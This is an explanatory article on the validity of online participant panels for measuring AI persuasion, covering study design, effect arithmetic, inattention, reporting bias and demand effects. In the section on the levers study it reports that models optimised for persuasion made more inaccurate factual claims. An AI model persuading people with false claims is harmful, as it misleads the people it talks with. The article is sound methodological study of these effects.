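# Validity of online participant panels for studying AI persuasion

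## How paid online panels are used to measure AI persuasion

Research on AI persuasion measures how much a text written by an AI system, or a conversation with one, changes what people believe, intend or do. The systems are mostly large language models (LLMs), like those behind ChatGPT, which generate text in reply to text. Most of the measurements come from experiments on online panels, which are pools of people who have registered with a platform to take part in paid studies. A researcher posts a study, and members who qualify can choose to take it for a small fee. Governments and AI companies consult the figures when they assess the risks of persuasive AI.

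### The platforms

The two best-known platforms are Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk). Amazon opened MTurk in 2005 as a general market for small online jobs, including surveys. According to Amazon's *FAQs*, applicants gave a name, an email address and a country of residence, accepted a participation agreement and waited up to three business days for a decision. Workers also had to supply tax information and pass an identity check. They then chose jobs from a list and completed them within a time limit. The customer who posted a job had 30 days to approve or reject the result, and the worker's earnings appeared only after approval. Approval rates also helped determine who gained "Masters" status, which gave access to more jobs, so workers had a reason to satisfy each customer. The jobs generally paid a few cents each, according to Mint's *Amazon shuts down Mechanical Turk*. Amazon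 set MTurk's permanent closure for 30 September 2026. New studies have to recruit elsewhere, though much of the older evidence on the quality of panel data comes from MTurk workers.

Prolific is a direct panel, which means that the company recruits and manages its own members. Denison (2026), in *How a leading AI research organization ran one of the largest AI behavioral experiments*, a marketing account that Prolific published, describes a "pre-verified" pool of British members and a waitlist from which the company drew more people when one persuasion study needed them. Pay usually depends on time. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, paid the people whose opinions they tried to change about £12 an hour. A third kind of supplier, the marketplace, resells respondents from many other companies' pools; Lucid is an example. (Amazon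 called MTurk a marketplace too, but in the looser sense of a place where workers and customers meet.)

Researchers use paid online panels because they can recruit thousands of people quickly, at any hour, without a laboratory. This matters more for conversation experiments than for ordinary surveys. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared AI systems with human persuaders, they needed both sides of a conversation online at the same time, so they opened the study for four hours a day and paired people as they arrived. They chose Prolific partly because earlier comparisons had found that it produced better data than other crowdsourcing platforms.

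### From recruitment to debrief

The largest experiments on AI persuasion so far show how such a study runs. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 19 models and 707 political issues, and the journal *Science* published the work later that year. They collected 76,977 responses from 42,357 people. (The preprint counts the responses as participants, which *Science* later corrected: many people took part more than once.)

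Between December 2024 and May 2025, Prolific supplied UK participants who were 18 or over and fluent in English. Participants first had to pass a short writing test. Those who passed read on a consent form that they might talk with an AI model, then answered basic questions about themselves. Software then randomly assigned each person one political issue. For the first set of ten issues, the researchers chose policies with moderate public support, because a person who already rates a policy at 98 out of 100 can move up only two points. They built the larger set from the polling company YouGov's topics and from stances that an LLM drafted, half of them left-leaning and half right-leaning, and then removed unsuitable ones by hand.

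Next, participants rated their attitudes for the first time, scoring their agreement with three statements about the issue from 0 to 100, and explained their view in their own words. The software then randomly assigned them to a condition. Most talked with one of the models, which was instructed to argue for a fixed position using one of eight strategies, such as storytelling, moral appeals or facts and evidence. In two of the three experiments, others read a 200-word persuasive message. A control group had no persuasive conversation. Conversations lasted two to ten turns. Participants could stop after the second turn and still be paid, but they stayed for an average of seven turns and nine minutes.

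Everyone then rated the same statements again, explained any changes, and answered questions about the conversation. The session ended with a debrief, in which researchers told participants what the study was about.

The control group's task varies between studies, and the task affects what the comparison measures. If control participants do nothing, the comparison combines the arguments' effect on people's answers with any effect of chatting for a quarter of an hour. An "active" control task removes most of the effect of chatting. In the later contest with human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues used such a task, having the control group chat with ChatGPT-4o about a neutral, non-political subject.

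### Reading the numbers

The treatment effect is the average difference in outcome between the people whom chance assigned to the persuasive AI and the people whom chance assigned to the control condition:

effect = (mean second rating, AI group) − (mean second rating, control group)

Suppose both groups start at 50, the AI group ends at 61 and the control group at 52. The effect is 9 points. It would be wrong to report 11, because the control group's drift of 2 points shows that answers move somewhat even without persuasion. The first rating still has a use. Researchers usually fit an equation of the form

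second rating = a + b × (1 for the AI group, 0 for control) + c × first rating

and report b. Random assignment already makes the groups alike on average, so the extra term mainly removes noise: people differ enormously in where they start, and the equation accounts for much of that spread.

Researchers call one unit on a 0 to 100 scale a percentage point, which is different from a per cent. In the levers study, the average effect was 8.34 points when the model was instructed only to be as persuasive as possible, and 10.60 points when it was instructed to use facts and evidence. The difference is 2.26 points, or 27% of the smaller effect, and news reports can use either figure in their headlines. An average effect of 10 points could come from everyone moving by 10 points or from a tenth of the sample moving by 100, so it doesn't mean that one person in ten changed sides.

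Other studies express effects in standard deviations, which measure how widely answers are spread. The standard deviation is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. For the ratings 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70, it is about 14. Dividing an effect by the standard deviation makes studies with different scales comparable. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) did this for seven studies that had used five-point scales, a 101-point scale and yes-or-no outcomes. It found that LLMs were more persuasive than humans by 0.02 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero. The result is weak evidence about current systems because the search ended in May 2025 and included models as old as GPT-3.

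A drawback of standardising is that a panel's composition can change the standardised effect even if each person moves by the same amount. A 9-point effect equals 0.30 standard deviations in a sample whose answers have a standard deviation of 30, but 0.45 in a more like-minded sample where it is 20.

The standard deviation is also why researchers use large panels. With n people in each group, the standard error of the difference (its typical distance from the true value by chance) is the standard deviation times √(2/n). If the standard deviation is 25, getting the standard error down to half a point takes 5,000 people per group. Adjusting for first ratings reduces this to about 1,800 if first and second ratings correlate at 0.8. But a study with dozens of conditions still needs tens of thousands of responses, and few recruiters other than online panels can supply them.

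### What the levers study found

Persuasive conversations moved opinion by an average of 9.4 points relative to control. The table shows this estimate alongside the other main estimates from Hackenburg and colleagues.

| Comparison | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Average AI conversation against control | 9.4 |
| The same, among people who disagreed at the start | 15.2 |
| Most persuasive combination of model, prompt and training against control | 15.9 |
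| The same, among people who disagreed at the start | 26.5 |
| Conversation against a written message, GPT-4o | 2.94 |
| Conversation against a written message, GPT-4.5 | 3.60 |
| Reward model added to open-source models | 2.32 |
| Prompt to use facts and evidence against the basic prompt | 2.29 |
| Tenfold increase in the computing power behind a model | 1.59 |
| Personal information about the participant | 0.43 |

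The reward model in the table was a version of GPT-4o trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict which replies would shift opinion. At each turn the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies, and the software sent the one predicted to shift opinion most. This raised the effect of a small open-source model, Llama3.1-8B, from about 6 points to about 9. The method added only 0.63 points on average to models that companies had already trained heavily. Differences in the companies' own training mattered more. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o produced an effect of 8.62 points, and the March 2025 version produced 11.76.

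Hackenburg and colleagues attribute much of this to the amount of information. Each additional checkable claim was associated with an extra 0.30 points of persuasion. However, the claims were often wrong. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was prompted to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts.

The 15.9-point figure estimates the effect of the most persuasive setup the researchers tried, which users of an ordinary chatbot would not normally encounter. The researchers used a statistical model to pick the 500 conversations whose conditions it predicted would be most persuasive, then measured the actual effect in those conversations. They made each prediction from data that excluded the conversation in question, which guards against picking conversations that looked persuasive only by chance.

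The study also included a follow-up after one month, when part of the effect was still present.

### Dependence on a few suppliers

Hölbling and colleagues pooled seven studies from a strict search of five databases. All seven studies recruited participants from paid online sources, with five using Prolific, one Lucid and one MTurk. Prolific supplied 12,061 of the 17,422 participants (69%).

The contest between AI and expert humans relied on Prolific even more heavily. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 6,923 people there as targets of persuasion, in conversations about British policy or a charity donation. The ordinary people who acted as persuaders also came from Prolific, including 1,154 who competed in a preliminary tournament, as did a separate pool of 2,634 people for them to practise on. In the main result, AI beat elite competitive debaters by 4.6 points. The researchers recruited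 as many people as the Prolific pool, their schedule and their budget allowed.

An earlier study had also come up against the size of the pool, and Prolific turned to its British waitlist to recruit for it. Denison's account does not name the client, but the 19 models, 700-odd topics and more than 91,000 conversations it describes match the levers study. Prolific's staff also advised on the design, reworded the study description to attract more people, advertised the study and sent members messages about it. This is normal recruitment work, but it means the sample depended on which members were free, saw the advertising and liked the description.

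Replication is weaker evidence when the studies all recruit from the same panel. If several teams find similar effects in separate samples from Prolific, chance is unlikely to explain the agreement. But a flaw shared by Prolific's whole membership would affect every study, and comparing the studies would not reveal it.

### Internal and external validity

A panel study can fail on internal validity (whether the AI caused the difference in answers) or on external validity (whether the same difference would appear among other people or in other circumstances).

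Random assignment is the main support for internal validity. Because participants are randomly assigned to talk to the persuasive AI or not, the two groups should differ only in that respect, whatever the panel's members are like. This holds only if the groups stay intact after assignment. In the levers study, between 1.7% and 3.5% of people left after assignment and before the final rating, and there was some evidence that the rate differed between conditions. Hackenburg and colleagues replaced the missing final ratings with those people's first ratings, which assumes the conversation had no effect on them, and the key results held. Even when the groups stay intact, random assignment can show that the AI changed people's answers without showing that it changed their opinions.

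Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026), in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, accept that experiments comparing attitudes before and after treatment are good at establishing causes. They object that the treatment varies between participants. Each participant's replies steer the chatbot, so no two people have the same conversation, and people differ in what they take the chatbot to be. In transcripts from an earlier study of a chatbot that argued against conspiracy theories, they found participants who dismissed it as naive. The average effect is still the effect of putting someone in a conversation with that model under those instructions, but this variation makes it harder to explain why the effect arose and therefore to predict what happens when the audience changes.

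Hackenburg and colleagues are cautious about the external validity of both studies. In the levers study, they doubt how far people would keep up long, demanding political conversations with an AI outside a survey, given how little attention many people pay to politics. They add that the conditions in which AI persuades best may be among the hardest to reproduce in ordinary life. In the later contest with human experts, they note that all the participants had chosen to take part, and that people who would never opt into such a conversation may respond differently. The AI's lead over humans held in 45 of the 49 subgroups they examined, which gives some reassurance about differences in age or politics, but everyone in those subgroups had signed up to a panel.

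## How flaws in a sample raise or lower a measured effect

Whether a flaw in a sample makes AI look more or less persuasive depends on the estimand, which is the exact effect researchers want to estimate, including the people and conditions it applies to. One possible estimand is the average change in support for a policy among British adults who talk with a chatbot for ten minutes. Another is the average change among all British adults who are offered such a conversation, many of whom would close the window. A participant who ignores the chatbot lowers an estimate of the first effect but belongs in the sample if researchers want to estimate the second.

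### The sum behind a measured effect

A participant's recorded answer can differ from their opinion. Call the gap the reporting shift, and count it as positive when the answer is closer to the AI's position than the opinion is. Each answer is then the opinion plus the reporting shift, and subtracting the control group's average answer from the AI group's gives

measured effect = (mean opinion, AI group − mean opinion, control group) + (mean reporting shift, AI group − mean reporting shift, control group)

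Because chance decides who talks to the AI, the first bracket is the average effect on opinion in the sample. That average is made up of the effects in different kinds of respondent, weighted by how many of each the sample contains:

**measured effect = Σ (share of the sample × effect in that group) + (average reporting shift in treatment − average reporting shift in control)**

The symbol Σ means "add up over all groups". Any single study will also miss this value by some amount through chance.

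*Generalizing from Survey Experiments Conducted on Mechanical Turk* divides doubts about generalising experimental results into those about the subjects and those about the experimental context. In the formula, unusual subjects change the groups' shares, and an unusual context changes the effects within groups. Reporting shifts are a separate problem because they can distort the result even with the right subjects in a realistic context. The formula leads to three rules about the direction of a bias.

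### Distortions that are equal in both groups cancel

If everyone in a study exaggerates their support for a policy by 5 points, the averages for the AI group and the control group both rise by 5, and the difference between them stays the same. A panel can therefore be a poor guide to public opinion and still give a good estimate of how much an AI changes people's views.

The rule holds for distortions that add the same number of points to both groups, but not for those that stretch or squeeze the scale. If people avoid large numbers and report only 80% of their actual rating, true averages of 60 and 50 become 48 and 40, and a 10-point effect becomes 8. *Accelerometer measurement error in a randomized physical activity intervention trial* describes a similar case among breast cancer survivors, where the motion sensors erred in the same way in both groups and still shrank the measured effect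 of the exercise programme.

Mistaken answers to yes-or-no questions can shrink a measured effect even when they are equally common in both groups. Suppose 10% of supporters tick "no" by mistake and 10% of opponents tick "yes". If true support is 60% in the AI group and 50% in the control group, recorded support will be 58% and 50%, so the measured effect is 8 percentage points instead of 10.

The error is much larger when only one group's answers are stretched. Nab, Groenwold and colleagues (2019), in *Measurement error in continuous endpoints in randomised trials*, simulated this with figures from a trial of iron supplements in pregnancy, which had raised haemoglobin by 6.9 grams per litre. Inflating every reading by 5% raised the average estimate only to 7.2, but inflating only the supplement group's readings by 5% raised it to 13.3. Haemoglobin is around 120 grams per litre, so a 5% increase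 adds about 6 grams per litre to that group's average. In a persuasion study with ratings around 50, the same 5% stretch in the AI group alone would add 2.5 points to the measured effect, even if no one changed their mind.

### Respondents who do not react pull the effect towards zero

Respondents who don't react to a message shrink the average effect. If everyone else reacts equally, the measured effect is the effect on those who react multiplied by their share of the sample. Researchers call this shrinkage attenuation. In *More than meets the ITT*, a guide to survey experiments that appear to find no effect, Kane (2024) puts typical estimates of inattention at roughly 15% to 40% of respondents. If those people took in nothing, an 8-point effect on everyone else would be measured as 4.8 to 6.8 points.

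In principle, researchers can reverse the shrinkage by dividing the measured effect by the share of participants who paid attention, but that share is hard to know. Attention checks, such as a question telling people to choose both red and green as their favourite colours, fail some careful readers who slip and pass some careless ones who guess right. Nakamura and Imai (2026), in *A General Statistical Framework for Attention and Manipulation Checks*, estimate the share using three imperfect checks. Three pass-or-fail checks have eight possible patterns of results, and the frequencies of those patterns supply seven independent numbers. Those numbers are used to solve for seven unknowns: the share who were paying attention, and each check's pass rate among the attentive and among the inattentive. The equations have a solution if the checks' errors are unrelated once attention is accounted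 for, and if attentive people are more likely to pass each check.

Nakamura and Imai applied the method to an older experiment in which 376 people read a news article about a planned Ku Klux Klan rally. An article stressing public safety reduced support for allowing the rally by 35.9 percentage points compared with one stressing free speech. The reduction was 39.7 points among people who passed all four attention checks. Using the method, they estimated a reduction of 47.9 points among the truly attentive, which implies that about three-quarters of the sample was attentive. The sample is small and the uncertainty ranges overlap, so the differences between these estimates are only rough.

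The correction can also overstate the effect. In a second experiment, on tips for spotting false news, 65.6% of the people who received the tips answered all three comprehension questions correctly, but Nakamura and Imai estimate that 83.6% understood the tips. Dividing the measured effect by 65.6% instead of 83.6% would make the corrected effect about 27% too large.

Their calculation also assumes that inattentive people show no effect on average. Lundmark (2025), in *Do Attention Checks Work in Removing Thoughtless Responding*, gives reason to doubt this for some people who fail attention checks. Excluding everyone who failed removed 77,119 respondents, 40% of the data. Of 66 comparisons, the effect was significantly larger among those who passed in 23, significantly smaller in 2, and not significantly different in 41. None of the experiments' substantive conclusions changed, and Lundmark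 concludes that the people who failed were still paying some attention.

*Replicating Experimental Findings with Online Panels* (2024), by the survey company Morning Consult, reports three well-known experiments run on three panels, with 2,000 responses from each. The company's checks flagged about 30% of the responses as duplicate, fraudulent or inattentive, and removing them made the effects around 30% larger on average. If the flagged responses had shown no effect, the increase should have been about 43% (1 ÷ 0.7). By this rough arithmetic, they showed about a quarter of the effect found in the rest. Morning Consult has a commercial interest in the value of its quality checks, but the direction of its result agrees with the academic work.

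Inattention may also help explain why effects vary over time. Peyton, Huber and Coppock (2022) ran 33 replications of 12 published survey experiments at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. The effects were nearly always in the same direction as in the original studies, but on average 73% as large. Peyton and colleagues suggest that respondents were paying less attention.

Kane warns against deleting participants who fail a check given after the treatment, because the treatment can affect who fails. If people who dislike a chatbot's arguments stop reading and fail the check, deleting them removes the most resistant participants from the AI group but leaves their counterparts in the control group. The groups are then no longer comparable, which inflates the measured effect.

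### Respondents who react or report too much push it up

One way a sample can overstate persuasion is by including too many people who are easy to persuade. In the levers study, the effect was much larger among people who initially disagreed with the AI's position. A panel with a larger share of these people than the public would therefore show a larger average effect, even if its members responded just as similar people elsewhere would.

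A measured effect can also be too large because participants report more change than took place. For instance, they may give the answer they think the researcher wants. If they do so more in the AI group than in the control group, the difference adds to the measured effect.

Random assignment makes the groups alike in traits people already had, such as their politics, their patience or a habit of pleasing researchers, but it does not stop the treatment itself from changing how people report their views. Participants who have spent ten minutes being argued with about rent control can see what the study is about and which answer is expected, while those who chatted with an AI about a neutral subject have far fewer clues. *Effects of differential measurement error in self-reported diet*, a study of how people in lifestyle programmes report what they eat, found that errors that differed between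 treatment groups biased the result more than errors that changed over time.

Medical researchers have studied the problem for longer, by comparing trials in which people know who received the treatment with trials in which they do not. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials*, a systematic review, found that knowing the treatment made no overall difference across objective and subjective outcomes combined (a ratio of 1.01, where 1 means no difference). For subjective outcomes alone, assessors who knew the treatment exaggerated its effects, by 0.23 standard deviations when the outcome was a continuous score. The exaggeration may be larger when patients report their own outcomes. *Blinding in Clinical Trials* describes a review by Hróbjartsson and colleagues in which patients who knew their treatment exaggerated results by 0.56 standard deviations. On an opinion scale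 with a standard deviation of 25 points, that would be 14 points, more than most effects in the persuasion literature.

That figure is a poor forecast for opinion surveys. Some of the gap may be real improvement in patients who expected a treatment to work, and the medical evidence is mixed. *The impact of blinding on trial results*, which covered 3,732 trials with yes-or-no outcomes, found a ratio of 0.90 for hiding the treatment from patients and staff, with a range of uncertainty from 0.77 to 1.05, which includes no difference. The estimate had a low certainty rating. The trials do show that random assignment does not rule out a sizeable reporting bias, which is a concern for persuasion research because researchers cannot hide from participants that someone is arguing with them.

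Researchers who can't measure a reporting shift can still work out how large it would have to be to explain away a measured effect. *Simple Sensitivity Analysis for Differential Measurement Error* (VanderWeele and Li, 2018) gives the minimum for yes-or-no outcomes. Suppose 45% of the AI group and 30% of the control group say they support a policy, a ratio of 1.5. If the AI changed no opinions, then talking to it must have made people at least 1.5 times as likely to claim support, either among those who really support the policy or among those who don't. For ratings, the reporting shift would have to be larger in the AI group than in the control group by the full measured effect, which averaged 9.4 points in the levers study.

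### Two invented examples

The numbers in both examples are invented. In the first, an AI conversation moves people in the target population by 8 points on average. In the panel, 10% of respondents are inert: they click through and show no effect. The other 90% react as the target population would. Answers in the AI group run 2 points ahead of opinions on average, and answers in the control group 0.5 points ahead. The measured effect is

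0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 0 + (2 − 0.5) = 7.2 + 1.5 = 8.7

When flaws in a sample push an estimate in opposite directions, fixing only one of them can make the estimate less accurate. Here, the inert respondents lowered the estimate by 0.8 points and the reporting shifts raised it by 1.5, leaving it 0.7 points too high. Removing all the inert respondents would raise the estimate to 9.5 if the reporting shifts stayed the same, making it 1.5 points too high.

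The other example concerns contamination, the share of responses that do not express a human participant's own views, as when someone has a language model write the answers. Let the true effect be 10 points and contamination be 9%. The result depends on how the contaminated answers differ between the AI group and the control group:

| Effect shown by the contaminated answers | Calculation | Measured effect |
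|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 × 10 + 0.09 × 0 | 9.1 |
| 10 | 0.91 × 10 + 0.09 × 10 | 10.0 |
| 30 | 0.91 × 10 + 0.09 × 30 | 11.8 |

The error always equals the contaminated share multiplied by the gap between the contaminated effect and the true one. Random clicking would produce the first row. A language model could produce the last row if it read the persuasive text and gave the answers of a thoroughly convinced person. Knowing that 9% of a sample is contaminated is therefore not enough to tell whether the estimate is too high or too low.

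### Noise, systematic bias and sample size

Noise is error that averages out to zero within each group. For example, two people mean to answer 60 on a slider, but one lands on 63 and the other on 57. In another simulation, Nab and colleagues added random error to the haemoglobin readings, which raised the standard deviation by 75%. The average estimate stayed close to the true value, but the share of trials that failed to detect the real effect rose from about 20% to 38%. Recruiting more participants can make up for this kind of error.

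Systematic bias is error that does not average out. The average error within each group matters, and an average over the whole sample can hide it. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), a paper on replacing participants with language models, gives an example that applies equally to people. If answers are 1 point too high in one group and 1 point too low in another of the same size, the average error over the whole sample is zero, but the measured difference between the groups is wrong by 2 points.

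Collecting more answers of the same kind does not reduce this bias. In the invented example, the true effect is 8, but the study's results centre on 9.5 once the inert respondents are gone. The table shows the typical 95% confidence interval, assuming a standard deviation of 25. If there were no bias, such a range would contain the true value in 95% of repeated studies.

| People per group | Typical 95% confidence interval | How often the interval contains the true 8 |
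|---|---|---|
| 500 | 6.4 to 12.6 | 84% |
| 5,000 | 8.5 to 10.5 | 15% |
| 50,000 | 9.2 to 9.8 | almost never |

A larger sample has a smaller standard error and therefore a narrower confidence interval. The 1.5-point bias depends on the mix of people who answer, so it is the same for 50,000 people as for 500. A bias that hardly matters in a small study is then enough to make a very large study's interval miss the true value almost every time.

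*Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) compared surveys of COVID-19 vaccination with official figures from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Two of the surveys, one run through Facebook and one by the Census Bureau, had more than 10,000 respondents each, and both persistently overestimated uptake. The Census Bureau's confidence intervals were wider because they were adjusted for its weighting, but they still missed the true rate in almost every wave.

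## Participants who answer as they think the researcher wants

A demand effect is one kind of reporting shift, in which participants change their answers because of what they believe the researcher wants or expects. The psychologist Martin Orne raised the problem in 1962. In Mummolo and Peterson's summary of his argument (*Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, 2019), participants try to be "good subjects". They use the recruitment materials, their dealings with the researcher and the experiment itself to work out what the researcher expects, then behave in the way that would confirm the hypothesis.

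Orne was concerned about laboratories, where a researcher can unintentionally reveal the hypothesis in person. An online survey has no researcher in the room, and Mummolo and Peterson note that theorists expected automated experiments to suffer least from demand effects. AI persuasion studies are automated too, but they fit that expectation poorly because participants spend several minutes talking with an AI that the researchers have instructed, and its messages are full of cues about the hypothesis.

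### Noticing, wanting and acting

Later accounts of demand effects separate awareness, motivation and strategy. A participant has to notice what the researcher expects, want to help or hinder, and know which answer would do so. Without any one of these there is no demand effect, and the average effect is small if each is only fairly common. Suppose that 60% of an AI group notice the hypothesis, half of those want to help, and 80% of the would-be helpers raise their answer by 10 points. The group's average rises by 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 10 = 2.4 points. (These numbers are invented.)

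Many participants in ordinary survey experiments don't know the researcher's hypothesis. Mummolo and Peterson asked participants to pick it from a list of six or seven. Of those who had received no hint, 33% picked correctly, compared with about 15% expected from guessing. Telling participants the hypothesis raised the share by only 14 percentage points in one experiment and 19 in another, which means many still couldn't identify it after being told.

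Participants may give the answers they think the researcher wants out of goodwill, a wish to conform, a misguided idea of contributing to science or a hope of getting something in return. MTurk workers also had approval ratings to protect. Other participants don't care what the researcher wants, and some, whom psychologists call "negativistic", deliberately do the opposite.

Deliberately giving the answers a researcher wants is harder than it seems. In a hiring experiment that Mummolo and Peterson repeated, each participant saw one job applicant, with either a stereotypically white or a stereotypically African American name. A participant who wanted to help the researcher had to realise that others were seeing a different name, then work out which answer would help produce the expected gap between the two groups.

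### Why AI persuasion studies are easy to see through

An AI persuasion study removes most of these obstacles. Participants see the same statements again after the conversation, so they can tell that the researchers are checking whether the chatbot worked, without having to imagine another condition. Those who want to help can then answer closer to the chatbot's side. Mixing left-wing and right-wing positions, as the levers study did, doesn't solve the problem, because the expected direction changes with the chatbot's argument.

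Treated participants get cues about what the researcher wants that control participants don't. *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth, 2018) gives an example of how much this kind of difference can distort results. Suppose a participant would give away $4 out of $10 in either of two versions of a game. If he thinks the researcher hopes for generosity in the first version and selfishness in the second, he gives $5 in the first and nothing in the second. The measured effect is then $5, although the true effect is zero.

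Researchers in other fields guard against this problem by concealing the hypothesis, sometimes with a cover story. One political scientist studying party loyalty told participants that the subject was news media in different states. Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues (2024) report in *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference* that the vast majority of published economics experiments use designs that mask the hypothesis, such as abstract wording and separate groups for each condition. In their review, *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026) conclude that good design is normally enough and that the potential impact of demand is limited. This is less reassuring for studies of AI persuasion, because a chatbot can hardly argue for a policy without revealing which side it is on.

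### Bounding a demand effect

De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth's method is to create demand on purpose, in both directions, and see how far answers move. Applied to a persuasion study, it would work as follows. The researchers randomly split both the AI group and the control group in two. In each group, they tell one half that they expect high ratings and the other half that they expect low ratings. This gives four averages, which combine into a lower and an upper bound on the treatment effect:

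lower bound = AI group told "low" − control group told "high"

upper bound = AI group told "high" − control group told "low"

The lower bound compares the AI group told "low" with the control group told "high", so demand works against the treatment. The upper bound reverses the instructions, so demand works in its favour. Suppose the AI group averages 62 when told "high" and 58 when told "low", and the control group averages 52 and 49. The bounds are then 58 − 52 = 6 points and 62 − 49 = 13 points. The 7-point difference between them is the sum of the instructions' effects on the two groups, 4 points in the AI group and 3 in the control group.

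De Quidt and colleagues applied this method to a test of whether pay increases effort. People pressed two keys alternately for ten minutes, some for a cent per 100 points and some for no extra money. Pay raised the average score by 541 points. When the researchers added a sentence stating what they expected, the bounds on this effect were 530 and 588 points. When they asked for a favour instead, the bounds widened to 177 and 949. Even the wider range excludes zero, so demand alone could not explain why paid workers tried harder.

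(The narrow bounds involved a repair. Among unpaid workers, those told that the researchers expected more effort did slightly less than those told to expect less, probably by chance. The researchers averaged the two groups, so the width of 58 points comes entirely from the paid workers.)

The method depends on two assumptions. The first is that few people defy the request. To check this, de Quidt and colleagues had about 1,000 MTurk workers play a game once with no request and once with a strong one. About 65% moved in the requested direction, 30% didn't move and 5% moved the opposite way. The second assumption is that the added request is a stronger signal than whatever the study already conveys, which is difficult to satisfy in studies of AI persuasion.

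The researchers' model shows why. Let d be the signal that participants get from the study's design and t the signal from the added instruction. Each runs from −1, for certainty that the researcher wants a low answer, to +1, for certainty that the researcher wants a high one. A participant who combines the two signals correctly ends up with the belief

belief = (d + t) / (1 + d × t)

In an ordinary experiment, the design might give participants a faint hint of what the researcher wants, such as d = 0.3. Telling them that the researcher expects low answers, with t = −0.5, then moves their belief to −0.24, so they lean towards low answers and their average is a valid lower limit. If a ten-minute argument with a chatbot gives d = 0.8, the same instruction lowers the belief only to +0.5. Participants still think the researcher wants them to agree with the chatbot, so their answers stay above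 their real opinions and their average is too high to be a lower limit.

A persuasion study may therefore need the stronger request, though this widens the bounds. It also has to keep the instruction itself from changing opinions. Someone who reads that researchers expect support for a policy to rise might take this as a sign that the policy is good.

### What the figure of 0.13 measures

De Quidt and colleagues ran seven experiments with about 19,000 participants, roughly 16,000 from MTurk and 3,000 from a representative American panel. The experiments covered 11 standard tasks, including dividing money with a stranger, investing in a risky project, choosing between money now and money later, and deciding whether to lie for gain. When the researchers merely stated what they expected, the results differed by an average of 0.13 standard deviations.

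This is the gap between the average action of people told "more" and that of people told "less" within the same condition. The authors think the demand effect in a normal study is usually smaller. The gap also doesn't measure the bias in a treatment effect. To bound a treatment effect, one has to add the gap in the treatment group to the gap in the control group.

A gap of 0.13 standard deviations is 3.25 points on a 0 to 100 scale if answers have a standard deviation of 25, 2.6 points if it is 20, and 3.9 points if it is 30. Some tasks had larger gaps than the average. People told that the researchers expected generosity gave away 38% of their money, while those told that the researchers expected less gave away 32%. In the risky investment task, the two figures were 52% and 47%.

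The stronger wording told people that they would "do us a favor" by choosing more, or less, than they normally would. The average gap grew to 0.6 standard deviations, which is 15 points on a measure with a standard deviation of 25. The gap in individual tasks ranged from 0.23 to 1.06 standard deviations. Gifts to the stranger averaged 43% when people were asked to give more and 25% when they were asked to give less. De Quidt and colleagues estimated from the key-pressing task that workers valued pleasing the researcher about as much as a 20% rise in their bonus.

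How large demand effects seem depends largely on which wording counts as realistic, so the same data fit two different descriptions. A 2017 working-paper version puts the favour requests first and reports significant potential for bias, while the published version leads with the milder statements and calls typical demand effects "probably modest".

Winichakul and colleagues later tried the strong wording on 732 people from Prolific, 756 from MTurk and 236 students. The Prolific participants moved by only 0.10 standard deviations in each direction compared with people who received no request. On MTurk the shifts were 0.15 upwards and 0.08 downwards. Winichakul and colleagues suggest that the subject pool may have changed since the earlier experiments, or that differences in design or quality controls made their participants less responsive.

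The next table applies these gaps to the levers study's average effect of 9.4 points. It assumes a standard deviation of 25, the same gap in the AI and control groups, and a measured effect halfway between the bounds. None of the gaps comes from an AI conversation, so the ranges are only illustrative.

| Source of the gap | Gap in each group | Bounds on a 9.4-point effect |
|---|---|---|
| Stated expectation, de Quidt and colleagues | 3.25 points | 6.2 to 12.7 |
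| Request for a favour on Prolific, Winichakul and colleagues | 5 points | 4.4 to 14.4 |
| Request for a favour, de Quidt and colleagues | 15 points | −5.6 to 24.4 |

Only the last row includes zero. Demand effects could explain the whole persuasion effect only if they were much larger in AI conversations than any that Winichakul and colleagues produced on Prolific, the platform that most AI persuasion studies use. A bias of a few points is much more plausible.

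### Experiments that reveal the hypothesis

Mummolo and Peterson tested whether knowing the hypothesis changes a treatment effect. They repeated five well-known political science experiments with more than 12,000 participants recruited through MTurk and the survey company Qualtrics. In each experiment, they told the hypothesis to a random subset of participants and compared the treatment effect in that group with the effect among the rest. Revealing the hypothesis made no consistent difference. In one set of tests, they told some participants to expect a positive effect and others a negative one, and neither group's answers shifted toward the effect it was told to expect.

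The researchers then offered 25 cents to participants whose answers supported the hypothesis. One experiment tested whether support for a military strike on a country developing nuclear weapons fell if the country was a democracy. The bonus increased this effect by 14 percentage points on MTurk. It increased the effect in an experiment on welfare by 5 points, a borderline result. The bonus had no detectable effect in the Qualtrics samples, possibly because those participants were less attentive. Some MTurk workers could clearly produce a demand effect, but they did so only when they had an incentive.

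Revealing the hypothesis is an imperfect test because some people have already guessed it, and their answers might inflate the effect in every condition, including the one with no hint. Mummolo and Peterson therefore identified people who had guessed the hypothesis of one experiment and examined their behavior in the next. The treatment effect was 6 percentage points larger among these people than among the rest, a difference that could easily have arisen by chance. If the difference was real and due entirely to people answering as they thought the researcher wanted, it would inflate the average effect by two or three points, since those who had guessed made up about 38% of the group. Mummolo and Peterson then subtracted three points from each of 40 effects in other published experiments. Two lost statistical significance, and four that had never been significant changed sign.

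*No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* (Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, 2025) reports tests on 2,254 Prolific participants, using a money-sharing game, a moral dilemma and an exercise intended to change attitudes towards a group. When participants were told the hypothesis, their beliefs about the study's purpose changed, but there was no detectable effect on what they did or said. The third experiment is the closest to a study of AI persuasion because it asked about attitudes and had a fairly transparent purpose.

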